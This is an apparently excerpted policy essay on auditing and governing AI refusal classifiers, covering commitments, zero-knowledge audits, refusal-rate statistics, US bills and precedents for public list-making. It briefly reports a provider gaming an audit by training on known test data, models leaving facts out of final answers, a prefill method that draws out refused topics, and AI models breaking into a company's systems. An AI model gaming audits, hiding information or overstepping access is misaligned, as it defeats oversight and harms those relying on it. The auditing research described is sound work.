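The NNSA could log changes to its indicators without revealing the indicators themselves. It would combine the list with a long random number, run the result through a hash function and publish the short value that comes out, which cryptographers call a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives a commitment's two essential properties. It is hiding, because the published value reveals nothing about the list, and binding, because nobody can feasibly find a different list that fits the same value. The random number stops outsiders from checking a guess at the list by hashing it.

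If the agency adds an indicator, the old value no longer matches the list and the agency has to publish a new one. Outsiders learn when the list changed, but not how. A judge or a cleared inspector can later demand the list and the random number, repeat the calculation and confirm that the agency had this list on that date. The commitment can't stop the agency from secretly giving Anthropic a different list, but an inspector who compared the company's copy with the published value would notice.

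Apple (2021) planned to commit publicly to its list of child abuse images by publishing the list's fingerprint and the match threshold for each version of its operating system. Users could check both on their own phones, so they would have been able to see if Apple lowered the threshold. An auditor could confirm, without seeing images or raw hashes, that the list met Apple's two-jurisdiction rule and that nobody had added anything. Apple also planned to send the same software to every phone worldwide, which would have stopped it from quietly giving one person a different list. Users have no such protection when a classifier runs on a company's servers, because they can't tell which version handled their request.

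In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer separate two doubts about such systems: whether the list contains what it should, and whether the software does what the operator claims. They describe three protocols that would let the public verify more:

- **Approval by outside groups.** Several child-safety groups certify the list with a threshold signature, which is valid only if enough of them take part, for instance three out of five. A government that controlled one group could not add an entry through that group alone.
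- **Proof of absence.** The operator proves that a particular lawful item is not on the list, without revealing what is. A newspaper could ask about its photograph of a demonstration.
- **Delayed notice.** People whose content the system wrongly matched eventually find out.

Scheffler and colleagues call the protocols practical but say technology alone can't fully resolve either doubt. A threshold signature is little help if all five groups approve whatever the police suggest, and a proof of absence helps only people who know what to ask about.

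Another technique caps the size of a secret list. *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a survey of content moderation on encrypted services, describes a method by Bartusek and colleagues that lets everyone verify that a list has no more than a set number of entries. With a similar cap, the NNSA could replace old indicators but not keep adding new ones, although one broad indicator can cover more than a hundred narrow ones do. Designers have paid little attention to such ideas. Of the 82 papers the survey found on systems whose users had to rely on the operator's honesty or secret information, about half mentioned transparency, and according to Scheffler and Mayer, only four made a proposal concrete enough to put into practice.

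### From a list to a classifier

These methods are harder to apply to a classifier, because proving that it lets one sentence through reveals little about whether it will let the next one through. Outside groups could sign the written rules, but the company would also have to commit to the classifier's threshold and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, since what it blocks depends on them. For Anthropic's newer system, the commitment would have to include the main model too, because the linear probe reads that model's internal activity.

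Someone also has to check that the weights were trained according to the rules. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which a company commits to its training data and weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The company can then use another proof to answer an auditor's question, such as whether a recommender system suppresses certain posts. An audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier, but both models are far smaller than a modern language model. The method also doesn't protect against manipulated training data, so a company could hide examples of a new category among the legitimate ones.

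*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove how a finished model behaves without proving how it was trained. The company commits to its weights, the auditor then picks the prompts, and the company proves the model's score on them, which can measure refusals. The proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check a proof in under half a second. These times cover only the model's main operations, so a complete proof would probably take longer. If each prompt needed its own 50-second proof, an audit of 3,000 prompts would take about 42 hours of computing. A company could do that once per version, but it could not produce a proof for every request on a busy service.

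The auditor has to choose the prompts after the company has committed to a classifier. In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a provider that knew the test data in advance produced a model that was over 99% accurate in the audit and less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine auditing schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to this sort of manipulation. A company that knew an auditor's political prompts could train its classifier to let exactly those through. The company sees the prompts during an audit, so the auditor needs new ones for each audit.

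Companies retrain classifiers often, and a commitment changes completely even if only one weight does, so it can't distinguish routine maintenance from a new category. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), which is about tracing where a model came from, suggests publishing a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when its input changes slightly. This might show roughly how much a classifier had changed, but adding a narrow category could leave the hash almost the same. The paper also suggests escrow, in which companies deposit the secret information with a third party that makes the comparison. Escrow is simpler, but everyone has to trust the third party.

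### An audit with numbers

Outsiders can also test a classifier without the company's cooperation by sending it prompts and counting how many it blocks. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 harmless political prompts at random from a large collection, and the classifier blocks none. By the rule of three, its false positive rate on such prompts is probably below 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

That average can hide a narrow category. A company might secretly add a category on avoiding immigration agents, with a classifier that blocks 5% of prompts on the subject. If one political prompt in 100 concerns the subject, the sample will include about 30 of them. The audit will miss the category if all 30 get through, and the chance of that is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If only one in 1,000 concerns the subject, the sample will include about three, and the chance of missing the category rises to about 86%.

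Testing each subject separately is better. If the classifier blocks a share *b* of the prompts on a subject, the chance of at least one block in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ. When *b* is 5%, 59 prompts are enough for a 95% chance.

| Share of prompts blocked | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one block |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

With 60 prompts on each subject, the same 3,000 prompts cover 50 subjects. The prompts on each subject have to differ in substance, because 60 paraphrases of one question will mostly get the same result as asking it once.

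One block does not prove that a hidden category exists. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 2,000, there is a 78% chance of at least one accidental block among the 3,000. The auditor should then test, say, 200 new prompts on the suspicious subject. A hidden category that blocks 5% of them would produce about ten more blocks, while the classifier's usual error rate would most likely produce none. Ten more blocks would still not show whether a government had asked for them.

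The auditor can use similar tests to detect a lower threshold for blocking. They send each new version 1,000 fresh borderline prompts, written by the same method each time. If the share of blocked prompts rises from 10% to 15%, the increase is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### What the audit misses

Auditors can miss a forbidden subject because they don't think to test it. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that automates the search. The program writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there, revealing subjects it would normally refuse to discuss. It found 31 of 36 forbidden topics within 1,000 prompts. This method works on refusals that a model has learned, but not on a separate classifier, which writes no answers to continue. Auditors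 would have to find the subjects it blocks by trial and error.

Rager and colleagues also tested a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. It resisted their method, but its quantised version, compressed to need less memory, still gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party. So an audit of one version may not hold for another. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour can also depend on the language of the question and on whether the model is downloaded or used through its developer's own service.

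A count of refusals also misses answers that steer the user towards an official line, which *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found even in models that refused nothing. Auditors have to read the answers, and they can't simply leave that to another AI system, because AI judges reported political slant two to three times as often as human readers did. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's visible reasoning with its final answers and found facts in the reasoning that the answers left out. That comparison works only if the company shows the reasoning. To improve auditing methods, researchers now also test them on models with real censorship. Earlier tests typically used models trained to misbehave, whereas *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored Chinese models.

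When a request fails, how it fails can help show where the restriction lies. Noels and colleagues distinguish error messages, canned replies and refusals that the model writes itself. Errors and canned replies suggest a separate filter, which a company can change without retraining the model. But an outsider can't see the filter's rules, and the company may suspend the account of someone who sends hundreds of borderline prompts.

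Testers cannot detect a classifier by sending prompts if it flags conversations without blocking the answers. Anthropic's nuclear classifier apparently worked this way in August 2025. To detect silent logging, someone needs access to the company's records. An outside tester could open ordinary accounts, send prompts on a sensitive subject and give the account names to an inspector with security clearance, who would then look for files on them. The company could not leave the test accounts out of its files because it would not know which ones they were.

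## Who should write which part of the policy?

Audits and change logs can show that a category has grown, but someone still has to decide what belongs in it. Security agencies, civilian testing institutes, AI companies, industry bodies, independent organisations, legislatures and the public all have some claim to that job.

### The candidates

Security agencies have knowledge that nobody else is allowed to have. The NNSA could tell Anthropic which questions lead towards a nuclear bomb because its staff maintain nuclear weapons. The White House relied on the same kind of expertise when it let the NSA's director decide which models its voluntary framework covers. But an agency that writes the categories alone will probably make them too wide, because people blame it for failing to prevent an attack and hardly ever for a refusal to answer a chemistry student's question. Its influence can also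 spread from the model to the customers. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Civilian institutes, such as UK AISI and the American centre, CAISI, can measure wrongful refusals as well as missed threats, and they can talk to people who lack a security clearance. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman quoted by Nolan, wants AI governance in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". CNAS proposes that the American centre judge jailbreaks with the NSA, which would give the centre access to secret knowledge.

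Companies understand their own models, hear the complaints and can retrain a classifier in two weeks. They also have products to protect, as Anthropic's category for distillation shows. Anthropic doesn't ask to write the rules alone. When the export controls on Fable ended in June, Anthropic called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". Equal rules would make it harder for officials to single out one company, as they did in June. Such rules would also cost a small developer more, relative to its size, than a large one.

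Secret indicators would be especially hard for developers of open models to use. Anyone can probe a downloaded classifier without limit, so the NNSA could hardly let an open developer train one on its list of indicators. A law that required every developer to use the list would favour closed models, even if Congress worded it neutrally.

An industry body could write one set of rules for all companies. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that leading AI companies have proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. It adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them. FINRA generally needs a federal regulator's approval to change its rules. GIFCT, which runs the shared terrorism database, has no such supervisor. Without a supervisor, the largest members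 of an AI body could write rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Independent organisations don't sell models or look for suspects, but they need outside funding, and few of their staff have security clearances. The Internet Watch Foundation, for example, gets much of its money from the internet companies that use its lists.

Legislatures can bind both the agency and the company, and voters can remove legislators. But legislatures are slow, and officials can stretch the wording of a statute. Public consultation brings in people harmed by wrongful refusals, but it can't cover indicators that the public isn't allowed to read. It can cover the procedure, which Protect Democracy is suing to see. Americans for Responsible Innovation, also quoted by Nolan, said of the White House framework: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

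### Bills before Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) in the US Senate in July 2026. It would make the voluntary review of new models compulsory. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. One that failed to do so would have a week to withdraw the model and hand it over, or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. After testing the model, the NSA would send the developer security guidance, which it could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding describes this as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" and notes that the bill has no process for settling disputes over test results.

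Warner gives an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST, the standards agency, the job of developing the evaluations used to decide which models are dangerous enough to count. The NSA and four other agencies would each appoint members, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts from inside and outside AI companies. Members would need top secret clearances. They would decide by majority vote, disclose their financial ties and keep minutes, though they could close a meeting to discuss secrets. A developer could contest the need to register its model.

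The bill doesn't mention refusal classifiers, but this division of work would suit them well, because the agency that does the testing doesn't control what counts as dangerous. One weakness is that the Commerce Secretary picks all the outsiders and the bill sets no minimum number of them.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and Trahan, would put a new civilian official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in charge. The Under Secretary would have to publish draft rules for comment and review the main rules every year. Private assessors, licensed by the government and independent of the AI industry, would examine the largest developers.

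The act also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for instance because a model gave help with a nuclear weapon beyond what is publicly available. Information doesn't count if people can find it in much the same form elsewhere, except in other foundation models. That exception closes a gap in Anthropic's jailbreak scale, under which every company could call its own leak harmless by pointing to its competitors' models.

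A third bill, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would put the Energy Department (the NNSA's parent) in charge of compulsory testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. So members of Congress who agree that testing should be compulsory still disagree about which part of the government should do it.

### Two lists that outsiders helped to correct

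The US select agent list names the microbes and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it registers with the government. Congress ordered the list in 2002 and told the agencies that maintain it to review it every two years. They publish proposed changes, take comments, and answer those comments when they publish the final list.

In January 2024, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024) proposed removing three agents, and the public had 60 days to respond. COGR, an association of research universities, thought a training requirement was too vague and suggested replacement wording. The final rule, which took effect in January 2025, removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock. In it, the agencies also explained why they were not adding hantaviruses.

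The procedure was open to everyone, but few people used it. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Possession, Use, and Transfer* (2005) reports that the first rules on animal and plant agents drew 36 written comments from universities, companies, non-profits, individuals and governments. A proposal in 2016 drew 35. Consultation on a technical list mostly reaches the professionals affected by the list. They are good at finding mistakes, but they don't represent the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots.

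It was also slow. That 2016 proposal already included dropping *Brucella*, but officials made no changes in 2017, and the CDC took the question up again in a 2020 notice. The removal took nine years, whereas Anthropic rewrote Fable's biology rules in two months.

The other list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", roughly meaning software that evades a computer's defences in order to take data or change how programs run. They wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments. The drafters tried to keep the text narrow by controlling the systems that create, deliver or command such software, and not the software itself. But they also controlled the technology for developing it. A researcher might therefore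 have needed an export licence to explain a flaw to a foreign manufacturer so that the manufacturer could fix it.

The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015 to put these controls into effect. It received more than 200 comments in two months, many from security researchers and companies who said the rule would obstruct ordinary defensive work. The department dropped the draft, and American negotiators asked the other countries to change the text. Katie Moussouris, who later assessed Amazon's report on Fable, joined the delegation as a technical expert. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. By then some countries had already applied the original wording, and Hewlett-Packard had withdrawn from a 2015 hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty.

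The Wassenaar drafters identified a real danger but described it in words that also covered related legitimate work. The people who did that work noticed the problem soon after the American draft came out. By contrast, when the same department's export bureau restricted Fable in June 2026, it did so by private letter and gave security researchers no draft to correct.

Neither procedure is fast enough for every part of a classifier policy. Anthropic released two more versions of Fable within five months of the first, and at that rate about ten would appear in the two years between reviews. Public drafting suits the parts that stay the same from model to model, such as the domain and the wording of the categories.

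### How independent is the American centre?

A civilian institute is a better author than a security agency only if it can disagree with the people in power. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had no permanent head. In April its director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

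The Associated Press relied on two anonymous former officials, but an earlier report is consistent with its account. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a story in The Information about a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

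Some people welcome the change because staff close to the President may get more money and attention. Elected presidents also normally direct the executive branch, and nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding. But an institute that drafts or checks classifier categories must sometimes tell a powerful official that his proposal is too broad. A CAISI employee who reports to that official, and has seen two directors leave within a year, has good reason to stay quiet.

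The centre was not well protected before the move either. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that officials had renegotiated its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would protect the centre more than a new reporting line. The FRONTIER Act doesn't solve the problem, because its Under Secretary would also depend on the Commerce Secretary for the job. Warner's board would have some protection, since its members would serve terms of up to three years.

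### One country's rules for users everywhere

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from Cairncross's office. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and explained the order of testing by saying, "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI.

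The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But for a few weeks one government, without passing a law, kept a foreign institute from checking safeguards that protect people in both countries.

Washington has this power because the company is American, but that doesn't explain why a programmer in Lagos should accept categories from officials she can't vote out. If the company instead accepted every government's additions, each user would be subject to all of them. If it ran a different policy in each country, attackers would pretend to be in the most permissive one, and repressive governments would get the lists they want.

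Apple's plan for scanning photographs suggests a better rule, under which an entry counts only if two independent jurisdictions have asked for it. The rule is feasible even for nuclear indicators, because the United States and Britain have shared information about weapons design under a treaty since 1958. British experts could check the NNSA's list without learning many new secrets. Such close allies might approve each other's requests too easily, but British officials would have little reason to approve an entry that served only American politics.

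A binding international list looks unlikely for now. Butcher reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) that Britain was preparing to call for international regulation. But a month earlier, the G20 countries had unanimously endorsed American principles under which governments should reserve new AI rules for genuinely new problems, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

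### A request to flag protests

Suppose a US agency asks for the nuclear classifier to also flag conversations about protests at weapons sites. An official could defend the request by pointing to 2012, when an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex, an NNSA site in Tennessee, and reached the building where the government stores highly enriched uranium. But nearly everyone who discusses protests at weapons sites intends to stay lawfully outside the gate.

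| Arrangement | Who would see the request | Who could refuse | What record would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private partnership, like the NNSA's with Anthropic | Agency staff and a few employees | The company | A revised list and messages, all unpublished |
| The White House's voluntary framework | The reviewing officials and the company | The company, at some risk | Possibly nothing in writing |
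| S.5061 | NSA staff and the company | The company, without a penalty under the bill | Guidance that nobody has to publish |
| Public rulemaking, as for select agents | Anyone | The agency after reading the comments, or a court | The draft, the comments and the agency's answers |

The private partnership depends on a few employees. If the classifier only monitored conversations without blocking them, a protester would not see a refusal. Anthropic could say no, but it could not be sure of the consequences, because two courts reached opposite results on the Pentagon's supply chain label.

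Under the voluntary framework, an official might raise the idea in a call during the 30-day review. After what happened to Fable, the company might not feel free to refuse. In an August letter, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators asked what legal authority officials have for the changes they request "formally or informally", how they record them, and how a company can rebut or appeal a decision (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

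S.5061 would help the company more than the public. The NSA's guidance may cover threats to the models and foreign actors' use of them for hacking, weapons or surveillance. American protesters fit none of these, so the company could cite the text and decline the request. But the request would probably never reach the board that keeps minutes, because that board deals with models' abilities, not the contents of a classifier.

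Public rulemaking would expose the idea at once, and civil liberties groups would surely object. But it gives the company the least freedom, because a final rule would be binding. An official who expected opposition would also have a strong reason to skip the procedure and call the company instead. A public procedure therefore needs a second rule barring companies from acting on a request for a new category until the request is in the official record.

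### The six decisions

The legislature should define **the domain** whenever the state helps build the classifier. A short list in a statute, such as nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, would plainly exclude protests. Because Congress might take years to add a new danger, it could let an agency add one for a year, after which the addition would lapse unless Congress confirmed it. Legislators can also write political categories, as China's rules show, but Congress would have to do so in public, and American courts could review the result.

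**The indicators** should come from whoever has the knowledge, which for nuclear weapons is the NNSA. Much of the knowledge about biology and computer security is outside government, so university scientists and security researchers should help write the indicators for those fields. An agency could still hide an unrelated entry in a secret list, so someone with a clearance who doesn't work for the agency should check every entry against the domain in the statute.

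**The wording** should come from the company, which knows how training turns a sentence into thousands of examples. A civilian institute should then publish the text and collect objections, because outsiders are good at spotting legitimate work that a category covers by accident. Companies needn't wait 60 days for those objections before using the policy. When the select agent rules began in 2002, the agencies issued interim rules and took comments afterwards.

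**The threshold** combines a technical estimate with a value judgement, and the two can have different authors. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering a harmful request and *C* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice when the expected harm of answering is greater than the expected cost of refusing:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which gives *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

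If missing a harmful request is 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one, the classifier should block any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. The company's engineers can estimate the chance that a request is harmful, but they have no special authority on how much worse one error is than the other. A public body should make that judgment by capping wrongful refusals in each domain, and the company should choose a threshold that keeps them under that cap.

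A security agency would object that preventing a nuclear bomb matters more than avoiding annoyance to any number of students. That is a good argument for a generous cap on nuclear questions, but a weaker one for cybersecurity, where refusals can themselves do harm. The senators' letter notes that when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work.

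The company can decide **the consequence** of a flag as long as it affects only the answer. Once a flag can send information to the police or an agency, legislators should set the conditions for sending it. The agency that wrote the indicators should not receive the flags directly, because that would give it more to gain from adding protesters to the list. The NNSA could reply that its experts can best recognise a real bomb plot, but they could still advise after the company's reviewers had found a serious threat and the police had taken up the case.

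**Approving changes** should be the job of people who neither drafted them nor benefit from them. Warner's board, with its clearances, recorded votes and mix of officials and outsiders, would be a reasonable model if Congress extended its work to classifier policies. The board would be too slow to respond to a new jailbreak, which a company may need to block within hours. The company could make that change immediately and let it expire after 30 days unless the board approved it.

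Deciding who appoints the board is harder. Large AI companies would want their own experts on it, and smaller and open-model developers would fear being outvoted. Congress could reserve seats for both groups and let its leaders from each party choose some members. The present bill has the Commerce Secretary choose every outside member, which would make the board a poor check on requests the Secretary supported.
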